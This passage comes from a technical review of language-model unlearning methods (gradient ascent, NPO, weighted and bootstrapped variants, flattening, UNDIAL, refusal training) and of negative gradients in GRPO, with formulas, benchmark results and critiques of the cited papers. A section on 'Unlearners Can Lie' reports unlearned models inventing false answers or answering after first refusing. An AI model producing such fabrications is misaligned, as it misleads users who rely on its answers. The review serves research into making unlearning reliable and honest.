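All three metrics measure whether the old answer is gone, so they can't distinguish a model that has forgotten one author from a model that has forgotten how to answer. Forget quality is better at detecting when a model has forgotten too much, because it compares the model with a properly retrained one, and forgetting either too much or too little can make the two differ. Li and colleagues added a judge model that rates how natural each answer is.

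The repetition resembles what squeezing produces, but squeezing at each position separately would favour whichever token was already the runner-up there, which would differ between positions. When the same word becomes the most likely at every position, it suggests that the updates also changed parameters shared by all positions, plausibly in the output layer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* that gradient ascent continued to have a large effect on that layer late in training, after its effect on the other layers had faded.

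### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow the overshoot. They took the DPO loss and deleted the preferred response, so only the push against the dispreferred one remains. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the current probability of a forget answer divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss is

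$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big]$$

As $r$ falls to zero, the loss also falls to zero and can go no lower. The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of $r^\beta$ is $\beta r^\beta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

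The NPO update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight $w$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.54 when the answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, and 0.013 when it has fallen by 50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 throughout and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

The ratio covers the whole answer, so when the answer is long, NPO's updates shrink after a smaller drop per token. If an answer's log-probability falls by 50, a typical token keeps 19% of its original probability in a 30-token answer and 61% in a 100-token answer.

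Suppose a step at full strength lowers an answer's log-probability by 1. Gradient ascent then lowers it by 100 after 100 steps, 1,000 after 1,000 and 10,000 after 10,000. NPO's weight, with $\beta = 0.1$, slows this decline, so the log-probability falls by only about 29, 53 and 76 after the same numbers of steps.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression with two labels, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimization (NPO). The proof assumes that inputs in the forget set hardly overlap, which excludes most of the effect that training on one text has on similar texts. With only two labels, there is also no third output that could lose probability. The theorem therefore describes how fast the model changes, but provides little information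 about damage to other outputs.

In their test with artificial data, both methods were run with an added loss on the retain set. Gradient ascent's error on that set still kept growing, while NPO's rose slowly and levelled off. On TOFU, only NPO and its variants passed the 0.05 threshold when the model had to forget 5% of the authors. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while largely preserving utility. The resulting model usually answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent but false sentences in the style of the original answers.

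Much of this success depends on the retain loss. In the 10% test, raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but a weight of 5 reduced forget quality again. The researchers conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts. With weights of 5 and 12, the method passed the threshold when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors, with utility above 0.55.

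### Forget text the model never knew well

NPO's weight depends on how far the answer's probability has fallen since unlearning began, not on its absolute probability. At the first step, $r$ equals 1 for every text, so the weight is also 1. If the model never knew the forget text well, NPO therefore starts by pushing down an already unlikely target as strongly as gradient ascent does.

NPO's weight also falls too slowly to help much in the first few steps. In the earlier four-output example, one step against the target output, which had probability 0.01, cut the probabilities of both bystander outputs by more than half. That step lowered the target's log-probability by only 1.8, which would reduce the weight from 1 to 0.91 if $\beta$ is 0.1.

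This follows from the formula, not from an experiment. TOFU can't test it because the models first learn the forget text in fine-tuning. It matters most when a trainer assembles a forget set from documents about a dangerous subject without knowing which the model has memorised. *Simplicity Prevails* identifies a related weakness it calls reference model bias. Measuring progress against the original model makes the weights ineffective early in unlearning and divides effort unevenly between texts that are easy and hard to forget. The paper therefore proposes a simpler variant, SimNPO.

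### Weighted gradient ascent

Wang and colleagues base the weight on the current probability instead. Their weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's update by $p^\alpha$, making the push on its logit $p^\alpha(1-p)$. The method works as intended only if the trainer treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. With $\alpha = 1$, it matches the penalty on plain probability described earlier, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is ordinary gradient ascent.

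The table compares the push on each token's logit in a 30-token answer, assuming all its tokens have the same probability. That probability starts at 0.98 in the first four rows and at 0.01 in the last row.

| Current probability of each token | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | Weighted, $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, at the start | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.016 |
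| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.000009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.000002 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01, at the start | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

Both NPO and the weighted method almost stop training against a memorised answer once it has become unlikely, but only the weighted method also avoids training strongly against text that was unlikely from the start.

The optimizer can undo some of this protection. The researchers trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of its gradient size and so cancels most of any factor common to the whole loss. If every token in the forget set is unlikely, the token weights shrink all the gradients and AdamW largely scales the steps back up. The protection is more dependable when the forget set also contains likelier tokens, because the weights shift the update towards those, or when training includes a retain loss, which then dominates the update.

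### What the gradient-effect study measured

Wang and colleagues developed the weighted method from a measure they call the gradient effect. At each training step they computed

$$e = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}(D) \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u(D_u)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the unlearning loss on the forget set $D_u$ and $\mathcal{R}(D)$ is the ordinary training loss on some dataset $D$. A negative value means that the step raises the ordinary loss on $D$. This is the aim if $D$ is the forget set, but it is damage if $D$ is anything else.

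Wang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and the 5% version of TOFU, and trained for about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, the effect on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000, and the effect on other data fell in the same way and on the same scale. Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20, forgetting could exceed the damage elsewhere, so stopping early would have avoided most of the harm. Apart from the embedding layer, the layers nearest the input changed most, which they take as a sign that unlearning distorts general knowledge.

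They blame the excess mainly on the factor of $1/p$ that appears when the gradient of $\log p$ is written as $(1/p)\nabla_\theta p$. This factor passed 10¹⁷ at around step 30. But $\nabla_\theta p$ contains a factor of $p$ that cancels it, so the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the target's logit never exceeds 1. The $1/p$ factor measures how unlikely the text had become, not the size of the updates. Their practical point about overshooting still holds.

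The next table gives their results for the same model and forget set. Every method included a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other data. Extraction strength is higher when the researchers need to supply less of an answer before the model completes the rest.

| Method | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, other data | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
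| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| NPO with a weight for each token | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Weighted gradient ascent removed nearly all of the forget set and preserved far more of the other data than NPO did. The model still lost over 40% of its extraction strength on that other data, although its utility score didn't fall.

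The methods rank differently on forget quality. On the paper's logarithmic scale, where higher is better, NPO scored −10.0 and weighted gradient ascent −16.3. NPO with a weight for each token scored −32.1, the same as the model before unlearning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and trust extraction strength more. The advantage of the newer methods is therefore clearer for preserving other knowledge than for matching a model that never saw the forget set.

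The weighted method addresses unlikely targets, but these results don't prove that this is why it works. Wang and colleagues describe its mechanism as a form of early stopping. A fair test would compare it with ordinary gradient ascent, stopped when the likelihood of the forget text had fallen by the same amount.

### Training on similar text at the same time

Another approach leaves the push at full strength and adds training on acceptable text. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, pair each forget example with several "normal" ones. For TOFU these were the most similar examples from the retain set, or safe replies such as "I don't know" if nothing was similar enough. In a group of $K$ examples, the forget example has the coefficient $-(1 - \tfrac{K-1}{K}r)$ and each normal one has $-\tfrac{r}{K}$, where $r$ is a smoothing rate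 chosen in advance, unrelated to NPO's ratio. Training pushes a text down if its coefficient is negative and up if it is positive.

The model learns the normal examples only when $r$ is negative, which also strengthens the push against the forget text. With one forget example, three normal ones and $r = -4$, the coefficients are −4 for the forget example and +1 for each normal one. Training on the normal examples can still help, because an upward push after a similar text partly offsets the boost that the downward push gives to other tokens.

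The results on the 1% version of TOFU varied by model. For OPT-2.7B, forget quality rose from 0.054 under gradient ascent to 0.405 with $r = -4$, while utility fell from 0.485 to 0.475. For Phi-1.5B, forget quality rose from 0.054 to 0.097 at best. For Llama2-7B, no smoothing rate improved on gradient ascent's 0.0068, although utility increased slightly. The forget set has only 40 questions, so a few changed answers can move these p-values a lot, and choosing the best of several smoothing rates after seeing the results overstates the method's benefit.

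Gradient ascent didn't break down in this test either. Llama2-7B's utility fell only from 0.624 to 0.599, so the TOFU comparison can't show whether smoothing prevents a collapse. The coefficients don't depend on how likely the forget text is, so training keeps pushing against that text even when it is already unlikely. At most, Pang and colleagues' method limits the resulting damage.

### Unlearning only some of the words

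Most words in a forget example reveal nothing private, so several methods lower the probability of only the ones that do. In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) score each token by hiding the nouns in the question and measuring how much the token's log-probability changes. That change makes up 70% of the score, and the rest comes from the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the distribution is flat. Training can then target only the top-scoring tokens or weight every token by its score. The paper reports better forgetting and less damage on three models, including Qwen-3-8B.

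The score doesn't account for how probable a token is, so it doesn't protect unlikely targets. Its entropy term might help incidentally, since pushing down a token in a flat distribution does less harm to other tokens. Weights based on probability have the opposite limitation, as they don't reliably pick out the revealing words. Wang and colleagues inspected the weights in their token-level version of NPO and found a high weight on "his" and low weights on parts of a prize's name, which was the secret.

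Applying unlearning only to the unwanted words is also not enough to prevent damage. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) found that NPO cut a model's utility from 0.76 to 0.11 when it had to forget 5% of the TOFU authors. They then used ChatGPT-4 to mark the unwanted words and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74%, and the general words in the same answers became less likely even though no update targeted them. Adding a supervised loss on the general words kept them likely and slowed but did not stop the decline in utility.

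Zhou and colleagues' last change addresses the cause of squeezing directly. It replaces NPO's penalty on the target's probability with a penalty on its logit, because a model can lower a probability by raising the logits of other tokens. In the simplified one-step calculation, this removes the extra boost to the top output. In the four-output example, lowering only the target's logit by 0.99 gives probabilities of 0.906, 0.060, 0.030 and 0.004. The two bystanders stay at about 0.060 and 0.030, whereas the ordinary negative gradient reduced them to 0.028 and 0.013.

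With the same marked words and supervised loss, the logit penalty preserved more utility than NPO at a comparable forget quality. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to testing whether squeezing is a cause of the breakdown. It isn't conclusive, because the model's predictions on the forget set also changed less with the logit penalty, so some of the benefit may come from weaker training overall. The penalty also doesn't remove the effect of similarity.

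## Unlearning experiments in which the knowledge survives in other words

Unlearning can make a model very unlikely to produce the exact text of the forget set, but the model may stay fluent and give the same information in other words. Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning.

One example concerns Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author in the TOFU benchmark. Asked which language she writes in, Llama 3.2 1B gave its memorised answer, that she typically writes her books in English to reach a broad, global audience. After training with negative preference optimization (NPO), which pushes less strongly against an answer as it becomes less likely, the average probability of the answer's tokens fell from 0.98 to 0.06. If the answer has 20 tokens, the probability of the whole sentence fell from about 0.67 to less than 10⁻²⁴. The model now answered, "She mainly writes in English."

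### Why word-overlap metrics miss it

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The new answer shares three words with the original ("writes", "in" and "English"). The original has 15, counting the halves of the hyphenated name separately, so the score is 0.20. The score was 1.00 before unlearning, so the metric indicates successful forgetting. But ROUGE-L gives "English", which is the information to be forgotten, the same weight as "in". An answer that repeated the original sentence with "French" in place of "English" would score 0.93, even though it would no longer contain the fact.

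The probability metric has the same weakness because it measures a single wording. The truth ratio includes a reworded answer, but only one, and it also improved, from 0.63 to 0.34.

### Surviving knowledge or a good guess

This example isn't conclusive, because a model that had never seen this author might also guess English. Several other examples have similar problems. Li and colleagues count it as a leak when an answer links one author's work to Taipei and another's to Baghdad, but both cities appear in the questions. In their best example, the unlearned model answered a question about a book by Xin Lee Williams with the correct title, "The Village That Vanished", which it could hardly have guessed.

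A model can guess close to an answer it was never trained on. In an example from *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the forget set lists one author as publishing a book every 18 to 24 months, and a model trained without the forget set answered every two years. Overlap with the forgotten answer is therefore evidence of surviving knowledge only if it exceeds the overlap from a model trained without that answer.

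### Where the probability went

Li and colleagues made this comparison in a second experiment. They used beam search, which looks for high-probability text, to collect varied answers from the original model, and sorted them by probability into a top 20%, a middle 40% and a bottom 40%. A second language model rated how close each answer was in meaning to the forget answer, and the top group was closest. After NPO, the model's answers were almost as close as that group and considerably closer than a retrained model's. This is better evidence than the single examples because it uses the retrained model's answers as a baseline.

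Early in training, the most likely answers became more likely under both gradient ascent and NPO. They later lost probability under gradient ascent as the model broke down, but stayed likely under NPO.

Training against one sentence usually makes similar sentences less likely too, as happened with rewordings of dispreferred responses in the preference-training experiments. Here the paraphrases became more likely, at least at first, so they must have gained more from the probability taken off the target than they lost by being similar to it. There was a lot of probability to take because the model had memorised the target.

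Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect, but it begins as a milder redistribution of probability. While the memorised answer is still the most likely output, every alternative gains probability. An alternative can start to lose probability only after another has become more likely than the memorised answer.

### Pushing down the model's own alternatives

Li and colleagues propose to train against the model's likely alternatives as well as the forget answer, and they call this bootstrapping. The token-level version replaces the single target token $y$ with a mixture:

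$$t_v = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{1}[v=y] + \lambda\, q_v$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the push goes to the alternatives. The weight $q_v$ is the token's share of the probability held by the $k$ most likely tokens, and is zero for all other tokens. Training treats the mixture as a constant and minimises $\sum_v t_v \log p_v$. Because the $t_v$ sum to one, the derivative with respect to the logit of token $v$ is $t_v - p_v$, and a step of size $s$ changes the logits by

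$$\Delta z_v = s\,(p_v - t_v)$$

For a token other than the target, this derivative is $-p_v + \lambda q_v$, and under gradient ascent it is $-p_v$. The paper's theorem also adds $\lambda q_v$, but its proof subtracts it. The plus sign is correct for the loss that the method minimises, and the proof differentiates that loss with its sign reversed.

Suppose the target has a probability of 0.7, a synonym 0.2 and a third token 0.1, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $k = 2$. The top two tokens have a combined probability of 0.9, so $q$ is 0.778 for the target and 0.222 for the synonym. The mixture is then 0.889 for the target and 0.111 for the synonym. With $s = 1$, the logits change by −0.189 for the target, +0.089 for the synonym and +0.1 for the third token.

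| Update | Target | Synonym | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent, one step | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Bootstrapping, one step | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent, one step of size 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent, four steps | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Bootstrapping, eight steps | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The synonym still gains probability in the bootstrapped step, but less than under gradient ascent. Most of the difference after one step comes from a weaker push on the target, since a smaller step of gradient ascent gives nearly the same result. Bootstrapping's advantage appears over several steps. By the time the target has fallen below 0.1, the synonym has reached 0.77 under gradient ascent but only 0.64 under bootstrapping. The synonym still receives most of the probability the target loses, partly because the third token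 overtakes the target after five steps and enters the top two, so part of the push then falls on the third token.

This advantage depends on how much probability lies outside the top $k$ tokens. If the top $k$ tokens hold a total probability $P_k$, the logit of a likely alternative changes by $s\,p_v(1 - \lambda/P_k)$, which is negative only if $P_k$ is smaller than $\lambda$. If they hold all the probability, $q$ equals $p$, and every logit change is $1-\lambda$ times the change under gradient ascent. Li and colleagues tried $k$ from 5 to 50 and $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.6. At most positions in a memorised answer, 50 tokens probably hold nearly all the probability, so the token-level method should behave much like gradient ascent with a lower weight on forgetting.

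The sequence-level version samples one to five complete answers per question from the model and adds them to the forget set, so it can directly target a sentence such as "She mainly writes in English". It can sample once from the original model, or at intervals during training from the current model.

If a model samples answers at its ordinary probabilities and gradient ascent then pushes each of them down, the pushes cancel on average, because $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = 0$. Sampling at a lower temperature favours the likeliest answers, so it leaves a net push against them. The pushes also stop cancelling when the set of samples is fixed, because training moves the model away from the distribution that produced them.

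### How much bootstrapping improved the results

Li and colleagues compared both versions with NPO and with representation misdirection unlearning (RMU), which disrupts the model's internal activations on forget text instead of lowering the probability of an output. The table gives scores for forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors, where higher is better. It also gives accuracy on WMDP, multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge where accuracy near the chance level of 0.25 indicates forgetting, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test that the model should still pass. The WMDP and MMLU results are for a different model, Zephyr-7B. All the unlearning methods included training on retained data.

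| Method | Llama 1B forgetting | Llama 1B utility | Llama 8B forgetting | Llama 8B utility | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Retrained | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| RMU | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
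| Bootstrapping, token-level | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Bootstrapping, sequence-level | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

On the 8B model, token-level bootstrapping and NPO have identical scores, and sequence-level bootstrapping scores only 0.01 higher than NPO on each measure. RMU keeps slightly more utility on that model and slightly more of the MMLU score. The clearest gain over NPO is on WMDP, where bootstrapping forgets about as much or more and loses far less general knowledge. When the 8B model has to forget 5% of the authors, sequence-level bootstrapping has a combined score of 0.60, against 0.53 for NPO and 0.54 for RMU. But in the same test on a 3B model, token-level bootstrapping scores 0.55, below NPO's 0.57.

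The token-level version also beat gradient ascent with a retain loss, by 0.59 to 0.52 on the combined score for the 1B model. The logit formula suggests that the two methods should be similar, so some of this gain may come from the lower effective weight on forgetting.

The opposite risk is that a method forgets too much, as in the results on the Harry Potter books, part of the MUSE benchmark. Both bootstrapping methods scored zero for memorised passages and for answers to questions about the text. Li and colleagues call this complete forgetting, but a retrained model scored 0.14 and 0.30 on the same measures. Their methods also lowered the score for retained knowledge from 0.69 to about 0.39. SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO, scored 0.22 and 0.30, with 0.60 for retained knowledge, so it was closer to the retrained model on all three measures.

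The sample answers also contain false claims and incoherent text. After token-level bootstrapping, the 1B model generated the fluent but false claim that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes mainly in "the Taiwanese dialect". The sequence-level version, which had the best scores, produced a long answer that broke down into strings such as "hers-been translation agony". The training lowers the probability of complete, fluent sentences that the model itself generated, so it may also suppress ordinary wording unrelated to the information being unlearned.

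### What a language-model judge adds and risks

A judge model can detect that "She mainly writes in English" gives the same information as the memorised sentence, and penalise gibberish such as the repeated "always". Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate answers from 0 to 5 for naturalness and for similarity to the forget answer.

The paper's printed instructions for the similarity rating are contradictory. They tell the judge to assess how well unlearning worked, but define 5 both as success and as identical meaning, which would be a complete failure to forget. The paper reports that bootstrapping gets higher similarity ratings than the other methods and takes this as evidence of better forgetting. If 5 means identical meaning, however, higher ratings would mean that more of the secret survived. The same paper treats a high rating as closeness to the original answer in its experiment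 with likelihood groups. Unless the scores were reversed before plotting, the similarity ratings are evidence against the proposed methods.

Even a judge with clear instructions couldn't distinguish a remembered fact from a lucky guess without answers from a retrained model. It would also evaluate only the answers that the researchers generate. Li and colleagues always chose the model's most likely next token, so the second most likely answer would not appear. If a leaking answer has a probability of 0.3, a user who samples ten answers has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once.

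### Flattening the likely alternatives

Zhai and colleagues try to leave the model with no favourite among the likely tokens. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flat}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{v \in T} (z_v - c)^2$$

where $T$ contains the $K$ tokens that the original model rated most likely at that position, and $c$ is a common value for their logits. The researchers set $c$ to the average of all the logits. Bringing the top logits together raises the entropy among those tokens, and a low $c$ also reduces their total probability. The push on each logit is proportional to $z_v - c$, so it stops once the logit reaches $c$. It doesn't grow stronger as the target gets rarer, as the push in gradient ascent does.

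The method applies this loss only to the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase, on the grounds that changing the beginning usually changes the rest. It applies no loss to the remaining sensitive tokens and keeps the model's predictions for ordinary words close to the original ones.

The argument for flattening rests partly on a claim about gradient ascent. Zhai and colleagues say that when ascent removes a target, the ratios among the remaining tokens stay fixed, so a synonym ends up with $p_s/(1-p_t)$, where $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the original probabilities of the synonym and the target. In the example above, the synonym would get 0.67 and the third token 0.33. This would be true if training changed only the target's logit. A gradient ascent step also raises the other logits, in proportion to their probabilities, so it multiplies the ratio between tokens $i$ and $j$ by

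$$e^{s(p_i - p_j)}$$

The ratio of the synonym's probability to the third token's starts at 2 and rises to 2.2 after one step, 5.0 after four and 9.2 after five. After five steps, the target's probability is 0.02, the synonym's is 0.89, and the third token's is slightly below its initial 0.10. The claim is therefore false for the simplified model, and a real network's shared parameters would change the ratios further. Correcting the error makes the original concern more serious, because the synonym gains even more than Zhai and colleagues calculate.

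On the 5% version of TOFU with Llama-2-7B, the method had a forget quality of 0.71 and a utility of 0.624, while NPO had 0.63 and 0.592. The retrained model's utility was 0.627. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method's forget quality was 0.92, and NPO's was again 0.63. All four forget-quality values are far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the gain in utility is easier to interpret than the gain in forget quality.

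News articles from MUSE test surviving knowledge more directly, because the benchmark scores memorised wording and answers to questions separately. In Zhai and colleagues' runs, NPO cut the wording score by 26% but the answer score by only 7%, the pattern spurious unlearning would produce. Their own method cut the two scores by 53% and 31%. However, Li and colleagues started from the same scores on the same benchmark, and their NPO run cut the answer score by 49%, almost to the retrained model's level. How carefully researchers tune NPO may therefore matter more than which new method they compare with it.

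Some of the method's details have weak support. With $K=1$, utility fell to about 0.0001, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to probability moving to synonyms. But utility measures answers to questions outside the forget set, which should hardly change when probability moves to a synonym of a forgotten word. They also say that training on more than the first three tokens adds almost nothing, but on Llama-2-13B, training on five raised forget quality from 0.50 to 0.58.

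A flat distribution also differs from the predictions of a model that never learnt the fact. Such a model still gives some answers a higher probability than others, for instance English as the language of an unknown author. Flattening can therefore make the forget text less likely than text the model has never seen. Zhai and colleagues tested how well likelihood separates the two, using a score that approaches 0 when the forget text is consistently less likely. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 0.14 and the retrained model scored 0.36. Someone with access to the probabilities could use the unusually low probability of the forget text to identify what the developer removed.

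### Choosing where the probability should go

UNDIAL (Dong et al., 2025) uses self-distillation to specify where the probability taken from unwanted outputs should go. Li and colleagues describe it as adjusting the original model's outputs to remove the unwanted knowledge, then training a new model to reproduce the adjusted outputs.

In a simple version, the trainer subtracts a constant from the target's logit, applies softmax to get a distribution $p^*$, and minimises $-\sum_v p^*_v \log p_v$. The logit changes are then

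$$\Delta z_v = s\,(p^*_v - p_v)$$

and they vanish once the model matches $p^*$. Training has a definite end point, so it can't keep pushing an unlikely target down as gradient ascent does. The ratios among the other tokens are also the same at the end as at the start, which is the property that Zhai and colleagues wrongly attribute to gradient ascent.

Preserving the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities protects unrelated tokens, but it also preserves the synonym. In the three-token example, subtracting 3 from the target's logit gives a desired distribution of about 0.10 for the target, 0.60 for the synonym and 0.30 for the unrelated token, so training towards it makes the synonym the most likely token. To remove the information, the trainer would also have to identify the tokens that express it in other words and lower their probabilities.

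### Training a model to admit what it has forgotten

A refusal such as "I don't know" would avoid both leaking the fact and inventing a new one. *Unlearners Can Lie* tests whether unlearned models refuse this way. It counts an answer as dishonest if the model reconstructs the forgotten knowledge, invents a substitute, or refuses once and then answers when asked again. By this standard, the false statement about a Taiwanese dialect is a failure even though the forgotten fact is gone.

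One study tested nine unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, using Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" made it refuse often, but it still chose the right answer to many multiple-choice questions. The knowledge had survived despite the refusals, much as it survived in other wording in TOFU.

Methods based on gradient ascent failed differently. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, E, models trained with these methods chose it often, but they chose E about as often when it contained an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. They had mostly been choosing E because it was the last option. When the researchers shuffled the options, the model trained with NPO chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

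These models also had extremely low entropy at the first token of the answer, with high logits for a few rare or irrelevant tokens. The more peaked distributions fit the squeezing account, but the irrelevant tokens, like the repeated "always" in TOFU, suggest changes in parameters that many positions share. NPO left fluent paraphrases in TOFU but produced repeated symbols here, possibly because TOFU models memorise the forget text before unlearning. A model is less likely to have memorised WMDP's technical documents, and NPO's weight does not initially reduce the update when the target starts out unlikely.

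RMU removed the hazardous knowledge and kept general ability better than the other methods, but the resulting model refused only 1.4% of the questions and often invented answers. The study's own method, ReVa, adds a second stage after unlearning. The researchers record the model's internal activations on 20 prompts that the model refuses, extract a direction associated with refusal, and train the activations on forget text to match that direction. This stage changes internal representations directly and doesn't lower the probability of any chosen output.

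| Training | Refused when first asked | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" fine-tuning | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

BLUR is another unlearning method that works on internal representations. The model trained with BLUR and ReVa still answered about a third of the questions the first time, but if it refused a question, it almost always refused when asked again. The follow-up was mild, meant to represent an ordinary user and not someone trying to extract the knowledge. In the multiple-choice test, the same model chose "I don't know" for only 9% of the questions, so its refusals did not carry over well to a different format.

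## Reinforcement-learning experiments, where findings conflict

In preference training and unlearning, the trainer chooses beforehand which outputs to make less likely, but in reinforcement learning the model writes them itself, so most are outputs it was already fairly likely to produce. Some researchers report that penalising these outputs concentrates probability on a few ways of answering, while others find that penalties preserve the variety of a model's answers better than rewards do.

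### How GRPO uses wrong answers

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on questions whose answers a program can check. For each question the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and the program gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. With two right answers out of eight, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With seven right answers, the single wrong one has an advantage of −2.65, so GRPO penalises a wrong answer hardest when it is rare in its group. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training.

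GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so penalising a wrong solution also pushes down its correct steps. But GRPO clips the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it. With the common setting of 0.2, it stops pushing a penalised token down once the token has lost 20% of its probability. DPO and gradient ascent have no comparable limit. GRPO's ratio resets to one with each new batch of samples, though, so the losses can still add up.

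Researchers measure variety in two main ways. Entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, measures how flat the next-token distribution is. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. With a large $k$, it shows whether the model can still find a solution in many attempts.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. A model with a 1% chance per attempt on each of two questions has a pass@128 of 72%. If training raises that chance to 60% on one question and lowers it to 0.1% on the other, pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, but pass@128 falls to 56%.

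### Why sampling from the model matters

A push against an output $y$ changes the logits by $s(p - e_y)$, where $p$ is the list of probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for $y$ and 0 for everything else. If the model samples each output at its own probability and every sample gets the same penalty, the average change is

$$\sum_y p_y\, s\,(p - e_y) = s\,(p - p) = 0$$

In the earlier example with output probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the model samples the top output 90% of the time, and each penalty lowers that output's logit by 0.10. The other 10% of the time, a penalty on another output raises the top output's logit by 0.90. On average, the squeezing from rare samples and the smaller reductions from common ones cancel exactly.

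Penalties therefore have an average effect only if they apply to some outputs and not others. Suppose training penalises only wrong outputs, and $W$ is their total probability. The average logit change is then $s\,p_i W$ for a right output and $-s\,p_i(1-W)$ for a wrong one. The table shows the change in each log-probability per unit of step size, for very small steps.

| Output's probability | Outputs at 0.90 and 0.06 are right | Only the output at 0.06 is right |
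|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.004 | −0.009 |
| 0.06 | −0.029 | +0.102 |
| 0.03 | −0.060 | +0.043 |
| 0.01 | −0.041 | +0.045 |

Training narrows the model's output distribution when its most likely output is right, and less common right answers lose probability. If the most likely output is wrong, training widens the distribution, and even other wrong answers become more likely.

Rewarding only right answers gives the same average update as penalizing only wrong ones, because the total probabilities of right and wrong answers sum to one, and raising the first therefore lowers the second by the same amount. This is true of any network, not only the simplified model. If a model's output distribution narrows after reinforcement learning, that alone doesn't show that negative gradients caused the narrowing.

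GRPO has a further safeguard at positions where all the answers in a group share the same preceding text, such as the first token. Penalizing one token there boosts the others, and rewarding one reduces the others. These side effects cancel because the advantages in a group sum to zero, much as they cancel for a pair of single tokens in DPO.

Individual updates can still cause squeezing. A group of eight samples has about an 8% chance of including the output with probability 0.01, and the pushes within one group won't cancel as they do on average. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPS* that although any particular unlikely answer is rare, there are so many that a batch will probably contain some.

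### Evidence that GRPO narrows the range of answers

Huo and colleagues trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 mathematics questions and tested them on five sets of competition problems. Pass@128 did not improve steadily, which they attributed to squeezing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, based on three models and five mathematics tests. The table shows pass@k averaged over each study's five tests. The ranges cover the three training-set sizes, and the last column shows each study's remedy.

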